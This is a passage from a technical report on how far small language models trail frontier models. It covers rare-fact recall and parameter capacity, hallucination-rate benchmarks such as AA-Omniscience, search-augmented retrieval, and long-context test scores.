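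| Computation replaces parameters | Short, if the work breaks into steps | Longer reasoning or more loops |
| Recall and reasoning use different weights | Short, if the user supplies the facts | Access to documents |
| Developers' effort | Long until developers target the skill | Practice and money |

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) comes close to testing these predictions. It compares more than 20 open-weight reasoning models on mathematics, science, coding, planning and following instructions. Most models that had become good at mathematics had not improved correspondingly in other areas. In a controlled experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a small model, on mathematics alone. The gains from reinforcement learning carried over well to other subjects, but fine-tuning on written solutions often made the model worse at general tasks.

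That makes it less likely that a copied way of working will spread to everything else. Yu and colleagues found gains in science and coding after training on mathematics, but all three of their tests had definite right answers, and two were multiple-choice. The same evidence only partly fits the effort explanation, because reinforcement learning on mathematics improved skills that weren't part of the training.

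A cleaner test would train a small model equally on two procedures of similar difficulty, one that a program can mark and one that needs human judges, and give it the facts it needs for both. If the small model came equally close to its teacher on both, differences in training effort would better explain the difference in lags. Human judging makes this experiment expensive, and for the same reason few testers have scored hard-to-mark skills consistently enough, across enough models, to calculate a lag.

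## Factual knowledge and made-up answers

Small models trail the frontier much further on rare facts than on mathematics, even though the founding date of a town is as easy to check as the answer to a sum. Being easy to check is therefore not enough for a skill to reach small models quickly. A model has to store each fact, and its number of parameters limits how many it can store. This limit is separate from how often a model makes up an answer to a question it can't answer, which some small models do less often than frontier models.

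### How much a parameter can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured the storage limit by training models on invented facts. They generated biographies of up to 20 million fictional people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. They picked these details at random, so a model could not work one out from another and they could calculate exactly how much information the biographies contained. A birth city chosen from 200 possibilities carries log₂(200), or 7.6 bits, and a birth date chosen from 67,200 carries 16 bits. One person's details come to nearly 48 bits, not counting the name.

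The researchers trained models of many sizes on different numbers of people. From each model's accuracy they calculated the minimum number of bits it must have stored, then divided by its number of parameters. When training had presented each fact about 1,000 times, the result levelled off at about 2 bits per parameter for models of every size and shape they tried. For a model with 26 billion parameters, roughly the size of Inkling 2 Mini, that gives

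26 billion × 2 bits ÷ 8 = 6.5 gigabytes

The same calculation gives 700 gigabytes for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Other researchers later estimated the limit at 3.6 bits per parameter, which would raise both figures but still give Kimi K3 over a hundred times the capacity of the smaller model.

Even so, 6.5 gigabytes can hold a lot of facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Real small models fall far short of that, and the same experiments suggest that training data is part of the reason. When models saw each fact 100 times instead of 1,000, storage fell to 1 bit per parameter. Junk text did more damage. When it made up seven-eighths of the training tokens, models that saw each fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge. Labelling the useful text,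 much as a web address labels a Wikipedia page, reduced that loss from twentyfold to twofold. An obscure fact may appear on only a handful of web pages, so a small model can fail to learn it even with capacity to spare. Better training data could in principle help.

Compression can also reduce how many facts a model can store. Storing each parameter in 8 bits did not reduce capacity in these experiments, but 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter, or 2.3 gigabytes for the 26-billion-parameter model. Many laptop owners run 4-bit files. The loss in practice is probably smaller, because Allen-Zhu and Li had filled their models to capacity with facts and because current "4-bit" files keep some parts at higher precision.

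Mixture-of-experts models store facts across all their experts, including those not used for a given token. A model with 32 experts used only 8.8 per cent of its parameters at a time, yet an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters stored only 1.3 times as much knowledge. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) likewise reports that extra experts improve memorisation more than reasoning. Gemma 4 26B A4B should therefore store far more facts than an ordinary model with 4 billion parameters, though the two do similar amounts of computation per token.

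### Testing released models on rare facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tests released models with questions of increasing obscurity, because nobody can count the facts in their training data. Li wrote or collected 1,400 questions, mostly from the Wikidata database, records of computer-science researchers and GPT-5, and sorted them into seven tiers of 200. The tiers are based on six landmark models of increasing size, and a question goes into the tier of the smallest one that can answer it.

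| Tier | Smallest landmark to answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Capital of Norway |
| 2 | Qwen2.5 7B | Composer of the Enigma Variations |
| 3 | Qwen3 32B | Founding year of Hunan Normal University |
| 4 | Qwen3 235B | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | Founding year of Eliot, a town in Maine |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia |
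| 7 | None | Where the Bolshaya Khopa river in Russia ends |

Across 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the average score. On that trend, a typical model with 27 billion parameters would score about 47 per cent. GLM-4-32B, a small model, scored 50.6 per cent, and GPT-5.5 scored 82.6 per cent.

Model size accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in scores (R²). Part of that fit results from the test's design, because Li used model size to sort the questions and dropped those that a smaller landmark model answered correctly and a larger one got wrong.

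He then asked whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. Scores on his questions rose by about 0.1 points a month, too little to distinguish from zero. Even at the upper end of his estimate, 0.33 points a month, a year of progress would raise scores less than doubling a model's size would. The table compares this with four standard tests, using scores that developers published for open-weight models.

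| Test | Models | Monthly gain at a fixed size, in points | R² with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 1.99 | 0.52 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Li's questions | 93 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.03 | 0.90 |

At a fixed size, models gained about 24 points a year on GPQA Diamond and almost nothing on the two tests of plain recall. Contamination may have inflated the gains on the public science and knowledge tests, but the contrast would disappear only if contamination explained nearly all of those gains. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, is a useful independent check because Li did not design it, though ten models is a small sample.

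More computation doesn't close the gap either. In 30 pairs of the same model with and without a reasoning mode, reasoning raised the score by 2.3 points on average and made no difference in the hardest tier. This fits the finding that running a looped model for more passes did not add facts.

A lag in months is therefore a poor way to describe the gap in rare facts. A small model can catch up with an older frontier model on GPQA Diamond because each generation does better at the same size. But new models with 27 billion parameters have so far recalled about as many rare facts as old ones of that size. If that continues, small models will not come to recall the rare facts that GPT-5.5 does. The trend covers open-weight models of all sizes up to June 2026, and Allen-Zhu and Li's results on junk data leave open the possibility that a developer will break it.

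### What survived the critique

Li's first version drew attention for a different claim, that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence reran his code and published their objections in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (2026).

They found that the code did not match the paper. Li's original scoring took off a point for each wrong answer, and his paper said that a model's score for a tier could fall below zero, but the code raised any negative score to zero. This helped small models most, because they guess wrongly on most hard questions, and it narrowed their gap to large models. Each extra point then seemed to require a much bigger model, so the size estimates for frontier models became much larger.

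Benjamin and Lawrence also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Roughly a quarter of the questions about researchers used a name shared by more than one established researcher. Another question asked which country Cape Simpson is in and accepted only Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson.

After they corrected both problems, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters. They don't trust that number either, and they take the size of the change as a sign that the method can't yet measure closed models. Li has since dropped the penalty for wrong answers and removed 89 questions, and his revised range for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

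In every check that Benjamin and Lawrence ran, scores still rose steadily with model size, and models of a given size still didn't improve over time. These are the findings that matter for small models. They depend on open-weight models, whose sizes are public, so the dispute over GPT-5.5 does not affect them.

In the revised results, total parameters still predict the scores of mixture-of-experts models better than active parameters do, but both predict them less well than before. Li's first version gave an R² of 0.79 for total parameters and 0.51 for active parameters, and the revised figures are 0.67 and 0.41. Benjamin and Lawrence point out that most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and such a narrow range lowers R² by itself. When they compared typical errors in predicting a model's size, active parameters did only 13 per cent worse than total parameters.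 But they also found that a mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion total parameters performs like an ordinary model of that size rather than one with 37 billion.

Li's new scoring introduces another problem, because declining to answer now scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1 per cent, well below the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 72.6. In the fifth tier, Sonnet 4 declined 85 per cent of the questions, while 3.7 Sonnet declined 15 per cent. Sonnet 4's lower score may well reflect how often it declined to answer rather than less factual knowledge.

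### Accuracy and hallucination rate

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a test from Artificial Analysis that measures a model's factual knowledge separately from how it responds when it lacks the answer. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The questions have short answers that usually only a specialist would know. Models get no search tool and are told to answer only if they are confident. Another model marks each response as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted.

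Three figures come out of this:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly, instead of declining or giving a partly correct answer.
- The index is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so it runs from −100 to 100.

Gemini 3 Pro's results show how accuracy, hallucination rate and the index are related. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports an accuracy of 53 per cent and a hallucination rate of 88 per cent. The model failed to answer 47 per cent of the questions correctly, and it gave wrong answers to 88 per cent of those, or about 41 per cent of all questions. It declined or partly answered the remaining 6 per cent or so. Subtracting 41 from 53 gives an index of about 12, which is within rounding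 of the published 13.

In general, with accuracy A and hallucination rate H as fractions:

share of all questions answered wrongly = H × (1 − A)

share of given answers that are right = A ÷ (A + H × (1 − A))

The second formula, which leaves out partly correct answers, gives the share of a model's answers that are right. This is often the most useful figure for someone reading the model's output, and the hallucination rate alone can be a misleading guide to it. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller sibling, had a hallucination rate of only 26 per cent, but it answered 16 per cent of the questions correctly and 22 per cent wrongly, so only 42 per cent of its answers were right. Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate was more than three times as high, yet 56 per cent of its answers were right. Haiku declined far more often, but it had many more questions on which it could go wrong.

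The index also favours knowledgeable models. A model that answers more than half the questions correctly can't score below zero, even if it guesses on all the others. A model with 20 per cent accuracy needs a hallucination rate below 25 per cent to score above zero. A model that declined every question would have scored 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models in the original paper. For a small model, accuracy and hallucination rate are therefore more informative than the index.

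### Accuracy follows size and guessing follows training

Inkling and Inkling Small, two large open-weight models from the same developer, show the difference. Artificial Analysis measured 40 per cent accuracy for Inkling and 31 per cent for Inkling Small, which has less than a third of the parameters. Their hallucination rates were closer, at 63 per cent for Inkling and 57 per cent for Inkling Small.

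Accuracy does not follow size exactly. Grok 4, which has 3 trillion parameters according to Elon Musk (cited in Artificial Analysis, 2025), scored 39 per cent, and Inkling matched it with a third as many parameters. Differences in training data or in willingness to answer could explain that, and Li's estimates of known model sizes were often off by a factor of two or three. But these exceptions are too small to offset a hundredfold difference in size.

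Hallucination rates vary widely among models of similar size. Li calculated a comparable rate on his three hardest tiers. Google's smaller Gemma models gave a wrong answer in 89 to 97 per cent of the cases where they could have declined, while GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano did so in 3 to 4 per cent. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini did so in 98 to 99 per cent.

Such a large change between generations points to post-training, where developers teach a model when to decline. One explanation for the high rates, which Jackson and colleagues cite, is that most benchmarks reward a lucky guess and give no credit for admitting ignorance. None of these comparisons changes only the post-training, so they can't show how much of the difference it causes. The rates also depend on the instructions. Li's general instructions asked for short, direct answers, whereas those for AA-Omniscience warn against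 guessing, so rates from the two tests aren't comparable.

### Small models and the frontier in late 2026

The best accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose from 39 per cent at its launch in November 2025 to 57 per cent in April 2026, when Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 first. By early September the best was 67 per cent, by Claude Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. These figures are approximate, since the score for the same model, Gemini 3 Pro, went from 53 to 56 between November and March. If small models have not improved on rare facts, as Li's results suggest, they are falling further behind in percentage points.

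The three models with the lowest hallucination rates in September were all small, judging by their names: MiniCPM5-1B at 1 per cent, G9v3-3B at 12 and G9v3-39A5B at 13. So even a very small model can learn not to make things up. But a low rate doesn't make these models good sources of facts, because a model can reach 1 per cent by declining to answer almost every question it doesn't know the answer to, and still know very little.

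In October, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience without the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the index and one other figure for two of the leading models, which is enough to calculate their remaining figures.

| Model | Test version | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Right, of answers given |
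|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 26% | 22% | 42% |
| Inkling Small | 1 | 31% | 57% | 39% | 44% |
| Inkling | 1 | 40% | 63% | 38% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 53% | 88% | 41% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 69% | 22% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 11% | 5% | 93% |

Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy is only about 6 points above Gemini 3 Pro's, but it gives wrong answers about an eighth as often. The comparison is inexact because the benchmark version changed, but it probably understates the improvement because the newer questions are harder. Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but has a lower index, 46 against 54, because it guesses more. Gemini 4 Argon, Google's other recent model, had the lowest hallucination rate of all, at 4 per cent.

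There is little sign that developers have trained on the test's public questions. Artificial Analysis compared scores on its public and private questions for 86 models and found an average difference of 0.2 points, with the private scores slightly higher.

SimpleQA is less useful for judging current models. Li says frontier models score close to its ceiling, and developers report scores mainly for their larger models. Some of the published scores also come from models that could search the web, so they measure search rather than memory.

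### Testing a small model's knowledge

The published scores average over many subjects, so they can't show whether a particular model knows enough about, say, Danish tax law. A tester can check this with a private set of about 200 short questions from the field, with answers taken from a document the tester trusts. The questions should range from facts that any practitioner knows to ones that most would have to look up. If they are all easy, the model may score as well as a frontier model.

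The kind of fact matters as much as the subject. For well-documented institutions and places, Li found that models recalled names 73 per cent of the time but founding years only 47 per cent. Models also made up years more often, giving wrong answers to 37 to 47 per cent of those questions, compared with under 1 per cent for capital cities. Someone who needs dates, doses or section numbers should test those. Each question should also contain enough detail to rule out other places with the same name, as with Cape Simpson.

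The tester should turn off web search, use the same compressed model file that will be used in practice, and tell the model to answer only if it is confident. Marking each response as correct, partly correct, wrong or declined gives the accuracy, the hallucination rate and the share of given answers that are right. A second run that requires an answer to every question can show whether the model declined too often. If many of the questions it declined now get correct answers, the model knows more than its accuracy suggested and is too cautious. If nearly all the new answers are wrong, it was right to decline.

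With 200 questions and an accuracy of around 30 per cent, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, so two models that differ by less than about 9 points may be equally good. Running a frontier model on the same questions shows how much of a small model's low score comes from the model and how much from the difficulty of the test.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with limited knowledge and a low hallucination rate work well with external tools, because they can pass on the questions they can't answer. A small model that guesses at nearly everything is harder to use this way, since its answers don't show when a search is needed.

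## Using retrieval and tools to fill knowledge gaps

A small model that can't store a rare fact can still look it up. Models of a given size have hardly improved at recalling rare facts, but small models have become much better at searching for them. How much of the gap search closes depends on how well the model can find and use the right text.

### How retrieval works

In the simplest version of retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents for the few passages closest to the user's question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The search may count shared words, as the standard method BM25 does, or use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

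One search is often not enough. To find where a library's architect was born, a system must first find the architect's name, then search for the birthplace. Search agents therefore work in a loop. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, describe a typical loop in which the model writes a query, pauses while the search returns five passages, then reads them and writes either another query or an answer.

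The idea of replacing stored knowledge with search is older than these agents. DeepMind's RETRO, published in 2022, had 7.5 billion parameters and searched a database of 2 trillion tokens. It predicted text about as well as GPT-3, which had over 20 times as many parameters. Later that year, Meta's Atlas, with 11 billion parameters, beat a 540-billion-parameter Google model on factual questions after training on only 64 examples. Both had search built into their design, whereas newer systems usually train an ordinary model to use a search tool.

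### The chance of a correct answer

A simple formula shows when search helps:

P(correct) = K + (1 − K) × F × R

K is the share of questions the model can answer from memory, F is the chance that the search finds the right passage, and R is the chance that the model reads it correctly. Suppose a small model knows 5 per cent of the answers and a large one knows 50 per cent. If both find the passage 90 per cent of the time and read it correctly 95 per cent of the time, their scores are

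small: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.86

large: 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.93

Search has cut the gap from 45 points to about 7. But if the small model writes poor queries and finds the passage only 40 per cent of the time, it scores 41 per cent, and the gap is wider than it was without search.

*Fathom-DeepResearch* (Singh, Singh and Moturi, 2025) reports both outcomes. The paper introduces Fathom-Search-4B, a version of Qwen3-4B trained to search the live web.

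| Test | Qwen3-4B alone | Qwen3-4B with search | Fathom-Search-4B with search | o3 alone | o3 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (single facts) | 3.8 | 67.7 | 90.0 | 49.4 | 96.0 |
| FRAMES (facts from several pages) | 14.7 | 27.2 | 64.8 | 43.2 | 86.8 |
| SEAL-0 (conflicting search results) | 2.1 | 6.2 | 22.5 | 14.0 | 49.5 |

Rearranging the formula gives F × R, the share of a model's knowledge gaps that search filled. On SimpleQA, this share was 90 per cent for Fathom-Search-4B, assuming that training had not taught it new facts, and 92 per cent for o3. On SEAL-0, it was 21 per cent for Fathom-Search-4B and 41 per cent for o3. Search therefore nearly closed the gap between the two models' scores on SimpleQA, which tests single facts, but widened it from 12 points to 27 on SEAL-0.

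However, the small model had help from GPT-4.1 mini, a closed model of unpublished size, which read the web pages and passed back the relevant parts. The comparison with o3 is also inexact, because o3 may have used different search tools.

### Training small models to search

Developers usually teach searching with the same reinforcement learning that they use for mathematics, except that each attempt at a question can include searches.

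*Search-R1* (2025) describes an early version of this approach for Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. In tests reported in *AdaSearch* (2025), the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 38.1 per cent on seven sets of factual questions, compared with 23.1 per cent when trained without search. Jayadas and colleagues' model has 0.8 billion parameters, and training raised its average on the same seven sets from 9.2 to 35.2 per cent. They chose the best version by its scores on those tests, which slightly inflates its result.

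Jayadas and colleagues also found that giving partial credit for answers that share words with the reference answer worked better than rewarding only exact matches. A very weak model produces too few exact matches to learn much from them, just as it learns little from mathematics problems that are too hard for it.

*Lucy* (2025) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter model with live web search scored 78.3 per cent on SimpleQA. Scores on harder tests have also risen quickly. On SEAL-0, Fathom-Search-4B scored 22.5 in September 2025. By February 2026, *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) reported 41.4 for a 3-billion-parameter model, and *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) reported 40.5 for a 4-billion-parameter one. The latter's table also lists 48.6 for WebLeaper-30B-A3B, close to o3's 49.5. Each developer chose its own tools, which may account for part of the rise.

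### Finding the passage is harder than reading it

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares models much more fairly by giving them all the same search tool and the same 100,000 documents. Its 830 questions are hard, and each takes about six documents to answer. Of the models tested, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b are small, and the others are closed.

| Model | Searches per question | Needed documents found | Correct answers |
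|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.9 | 8% | 10% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 1.9 | 17% | 13% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 23.9 | 49% | 35% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.7 | 37% | 35% |
| o3 | 24.0 | 73% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 21.7 | 79% | 70% |

The researchers then gave two of the models all the documents they needed, so neither had to search. Qwen3-32B answered 83 per cent of the questions correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 93 per cent. Six points of that ten-point gap came from questions whose documents were too long for Qwen3-32B to process. If neither model could answer any of the questions without the documents, F for the full task is 10.4 ÷ 83.3, or 12 per cent, for Qwen3-32B, and 35.4 ÷ 93.5, or 38 per cent, for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 was therefore three times as good at finding the documents it needed, but only 1.1 times as good at using them.

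Qwen3-32B's main fault was stopping after one search, but gpt-oss-20b shows that a small model can keep searching. However, gpt-oss-20b found more of the needed documents than GPT-4.1 without answering more questions correctly. Combining facts from many searches seems to be a separate weakness, and tests that supply the right documents all at once don't fully measure it.

Very small models also search too little, although they have more to look up. In *Search, Do not Guess*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on successful searches by Qwen3-32B. The student still made 1.9 searches per question, compared with its teacher's 3.0, and often guessed instead. The teacher had relied on memory for some steps in the training examples, and the student copied this without having the teacher's knowledge.

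When the researchers kept only examples in which the teacher looked everything up, the student's score on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need two linked facts, rose from 47.9 to 57.6, close to the teacher's 60.3. The student's score fell by 4.8 points when it was allowed to answer just its most confident 5 per cent of queries from memory, while the teacher's fell by 0.3. Always searching is therefore a sensible rule for a model this small, but it doesn't teach the model to recognise what it doesn't know. *AdaSearch* reports that the search-trained 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.1 out of 100 for deciding when a search is necessary.

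#### A conflicting result on reading

Pandey (2026) concludes in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* that the main problem for models with up to 7 billion parameters is reading the retrieved text. Even when given a passage containing the answer, a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered only 14.6 per cent of the questions it couldn't answer from memory. More lenient marking raised that to about 21 per cent.

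The passages may not have been very useful, though. Pandey drew them from about 2 per cent of English Wikipedia and required only that they contain the words of the answer, which a passage about something else can do. The collection held a matching passage for 76 per cent of the questions, but the best search method ranked one in its top 20 for only 23 per cent, which suggests that many of the matches were accidental. Declining to answer from such a passage would be right, and refusals made up 24 per cent of the 7-billion-parameter model's failures.

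Singh and colleagues found that search raised the SimpleQA score of a Qwen2.5 model of the same size from 4.0 to 50.8 per cent, although GPT-4.1 mini read the pages. Liu and colleagues gave their 1.7-billion-parameter student model the evidence its teacher had found, and it answered 74.7 per cent of questions correctly, though only on questions the teacher had got right. Small models probably read somewhat worse than large ones, but Pandey's figure is too low to use for planning.

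### Passages that mislead

The formula assumes that search never makes a model abandon an answer it already had right. If search spoils a share S of those answers, the first term becomes K × (1 − S). In Pandey's experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model knew 18.5 per cent of the answers. Ordinary search spoiled 51.2 per cent of those and supplied 8.0 per cent of the rest:

0.185 × 0.488 + 0.815 × 0.080 = 0.155

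The model did worse with search than without it, because the search usually found nothing useful.

Large models also rely on their own guesses when they search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six large open-weight models on a collection that no longer held the documents supporting the answers. Without search, the models answered an average of 26.1 per cent of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts. When they searched this collection, the average fell to 6.2 per cent. More than half of their queries came from their own guesses rather than from what they had read. Stored knowledge therefore helps a large model decide what to search for, and a small model lacks this advantage even with the same tool.

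Training can make a small model less sensitive to failed searches. When Liu and colleagues replaced a tenth of the search results with failed ones, their first student model lost 12.1 points, while the students trained to look everything up lost about 2.

The ability to judge which of several conflicting sources to trust is harder to measure fairly. In *SealQA* (2025), search raised GPT-5's score from 36.4 to 62.7 per cent on the harder of two question sets, but gpt-oss-20b's only from 1.8 to 5.4. GPT-5 used ChatGPT's built-in search, whereas gpt-oss-20b had search results pasted into its prompt. GPT-5 mini, which also used the built-in search, rose from 11.8 to 58.2. Its size is unpublished, but it scored far below GPT-5 without search and nearly matched it with search, so the difference in search tools may explain much of gpt-oss-20b's poor result.

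### Retrieving instructions as well as facts

A textbook page may contain the right fact among irrelevant ones without explaining how to apply it. In *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models*, Alkiek, Jurgens and Vydiswaran (2025) instead give the model text written for the kind of question it faces. The work dates from October 2025, but the results below come from a later revision with 2026 models.

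GPT-5 wrote an instruction of about 280 words for each group of similar problems among a test's training questions. Each instruction gives the background facts, a procedure and the common mistakes. When a new question arrives, a search adds the five most relevant instructions to the small model's prompt. GPT-5 isn't used at that stage, and the small model needs no further training.

The table gives average accuracy for five small models, including Qwen 3.5 4B and Gemma 4 E4B. GPT-5 answered without any retrieved text.

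| Test | Small models alone | With textbook passages | With instructions | GPT-5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams | 64.3 | 68.1 | 74.9 | 94.7 |
| Professional law | 50.9 | Not tested | 54.2 | 88.9 |
| Mathematics word problems | 84.1 | Not tested | 86.5 | 90.0 |

Instructions closed about a third of the gap on medicine but less than a tenth on law. Five instructions chosen at random lowered the scores, so the content of the instructions mattered.

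Surprisingly, most of the improvement in medicine came from the background facts. Of the questions that a model had got wrong in all five attempts, the facts alone fixed 20 per cent, whereas longer reasoning or voting among several answers fixed less than 7 per cent. Instructions seem to beat textbook passages partly because they contain fewer distractions. GPT-5 classified the passages as likely to push a reader towards a wrong option on 22 per cent of questions, and the instructions on 9 per cent.

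The method needs a supply of solved problems similar to the ones the model will face. All three tests were also multiple-choice, so they don't measure how well small models follow instructions when writing their own answers.

### Code and calculators

A calculator makes up for a small model's unreliable arithmetic, and a code interpreter does the same for longer calculations, such as sorting a table or counting the days between two dates. The model still has to turn the problem into correct code. *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (2025) reports that most models with under 7 billion parameters couldn't do this reliably from a prompt alone, and often wrote code that was wrong or couldn't be parsed. After training on a teacher model's examples of running searches and code, they matched models two to four times their size that had trained only on written reasoning.

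### When a small model with tools has caught up

Fathom-Search-4B scored 90.0 on SimpleQA with search, while o3 scored 49.4 without search and 96.0 with it. A fair comparison gives both models the same search engine, documents and page reader, and the same limit on searches. The choice of search engine can affect the score more than the choice of model. When Chen and colleagues replaced BM25 with an embedding search, GPT-4.1's score rose from 14.6 to 35.4 per cent.

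Developers' own comparisons rarely meet this standard. *REDSearcher* (2026) reports a score of 80.1 for a 30-billion-parameter model on GAIA, a test of assistant tasks that need tools, compared with 76.7 for GPT-5. Taken at face value, these scores mean the small model caught up in six months. But *K-BrowseComp* (2026) gave models the same software and tested them on hard questions about Korea. GPT-5.5 scored 45.7 per cent, while the best small model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 23.3. Weaker knowledge of Korea may have lowered Gemma's score, and neither test shows how long the lag is for other kinds of search.

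A small model with tools has caught up on a type of question when it scores as well as the frontier model under the same conditions, on questions like those its owner will ask. Small models are close to frontier models at looking up single facts, but still well behind on questions that need many searches.

Questions about recent events are the fairest test, because neither small nor large models can answer them from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* uses facts less than 90 days old, and every model it tested scored below 2 per cent without search. All of those models were large, so it is unknown how far small models lag on such questions.

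For offline use, the test needs to run with a local search index, which also takes up memory. The compressed Wikipedia index that Jayadas and colleagues used needs about 16 GB, as much as many laptops have.

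## Using long contexts

A user who already has the right document can skip the search and paste the whole text into the prompt. Small models now accept very long inputs. According to Google's *Gemma 4*, the two phone-sized Gemma models take up to 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, and the larger ones take up to 256,000. Small models are good at finding a sentence in a long input, but much worse at tasks that depend on many parts of it at once. Unlike the recall of rare facts, this ability has improved quickly in models of a given size.

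### Advertised and effective length

A model's advertised window is the longest input it accepts. Its effective context length, which varies by task, is the longest input on which it performs nearly as well as it does on short ones. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gives scores for two small models on QA-1 and NoLiMa. QA-1 consists of questions about documents mixed with irrelevant ones. NoLiMa questions are also about information in a long text, but they share no words with the answer that would help locate it.

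| Input in tokens | Qwen2.5-7B, QA-1 | Qwen3-4B, QA-1 | Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 86.4 | 85.2 | 36.7 | 30.6 |
| 8,000 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 32.9 | 19.4 |
| 16,000 | 80.8 | 77.0 | 27.2 | 10.3 |
| 32,000 | 77.0 | 75.4 | 17.2 | 4.0 |
| 64,000 | 71.4 | 69.8 | Not tested | Not tested |

A model's effective length here is the longest context at which it keeps at least 85 per cent of its score at 4,000 tokens. On QA-1, this is 32,000 tokens for both the 4-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models, and their scores are within four points of each other at every length. On NoLiMa, the 7-billion-parameter model has an effective length of 8,000 tokens, but the 4-billion-parameter model is already below the cut-off at that length. The gap between their NoLiMa scores grows from 6 points at 4,000 tokens to 13 at 32,000.

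Anyone can run a similar check on their own documents by asking a model 50 questions about one chapter, then repeating them with that chapter in the middle of longer and longer files. The length at which the answers get noticeably worse is the effective length for that kind of question.

### Tests from easy to hard

The NoLiMa example below, which *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) quotes, comes from the test itself. The others are illustrations of each format.

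| Test | What the model must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Needle in a haystack | Find one planted sentence | "The archive's door code is 4417" sits among unrelated essays. What is the door code? |
| NoLiMa | Find it without shared words | "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House." Which character has been to Dresden? |
| MRCR | Tell similar items apart | A long chat contains eight poems about penguins. Copy out the third. |
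| GraphWalks | Follow links through a list | Given thousands of lines such as "A → F", which nodes are two steps from A? |
| NoCha | Judge claims about a whole novel | Two nearly identical claims about the plot. Which is true? |
| LongBench v2 | Answer multiple-choice questions about documents, chats or code | Which of four statements fits all of these reports? |

A good score on the first test means little by itself. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which introduced NoCha, points out that a planted sentence is easier to find because it is unrelated to the text around it. RULER, a widely used set of synthetic tests, adds several kinds of planted item but still mainly tests whether a model can find information.

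### Scores by model size and length

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) has results for five small models from one family. The "E" in E2B and E4B stands for "effective" parameters, a count that excludes the models' large lookup tables. With those tables included, the models have 5 and 8 billion parameters. The last row shows Google's previous generation.

| Model | RULER, 32,000 tokens | RULER, 128,000 tokens | GraphWalks, up to 128,000 | MRCR with 8 items, 128,000 |
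|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.8 | 96.4 | 82.3 | 66.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 97.3 | 89.8 | 72.6 | 44.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 96.4 | 91.2 | 71.0 | 43.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 95.2 | 86.6 | 50.9 | 25.4 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 83.0 | 70.4 | 4.1 | 19.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 91.1 | 66.0 | 32.8 | 13.5 |

E4B makes 1.5 times as many errors on RULER as the 31-billion-parameter model at 32,000 tokens, and 3.7 times as many at 128,000. The models differ more on the harder tests, with a gap of 41 points on MRCR. The Gemma 4 models used their reasoning mode for MRCR but not for the other two tests, so the columns are not comparable.

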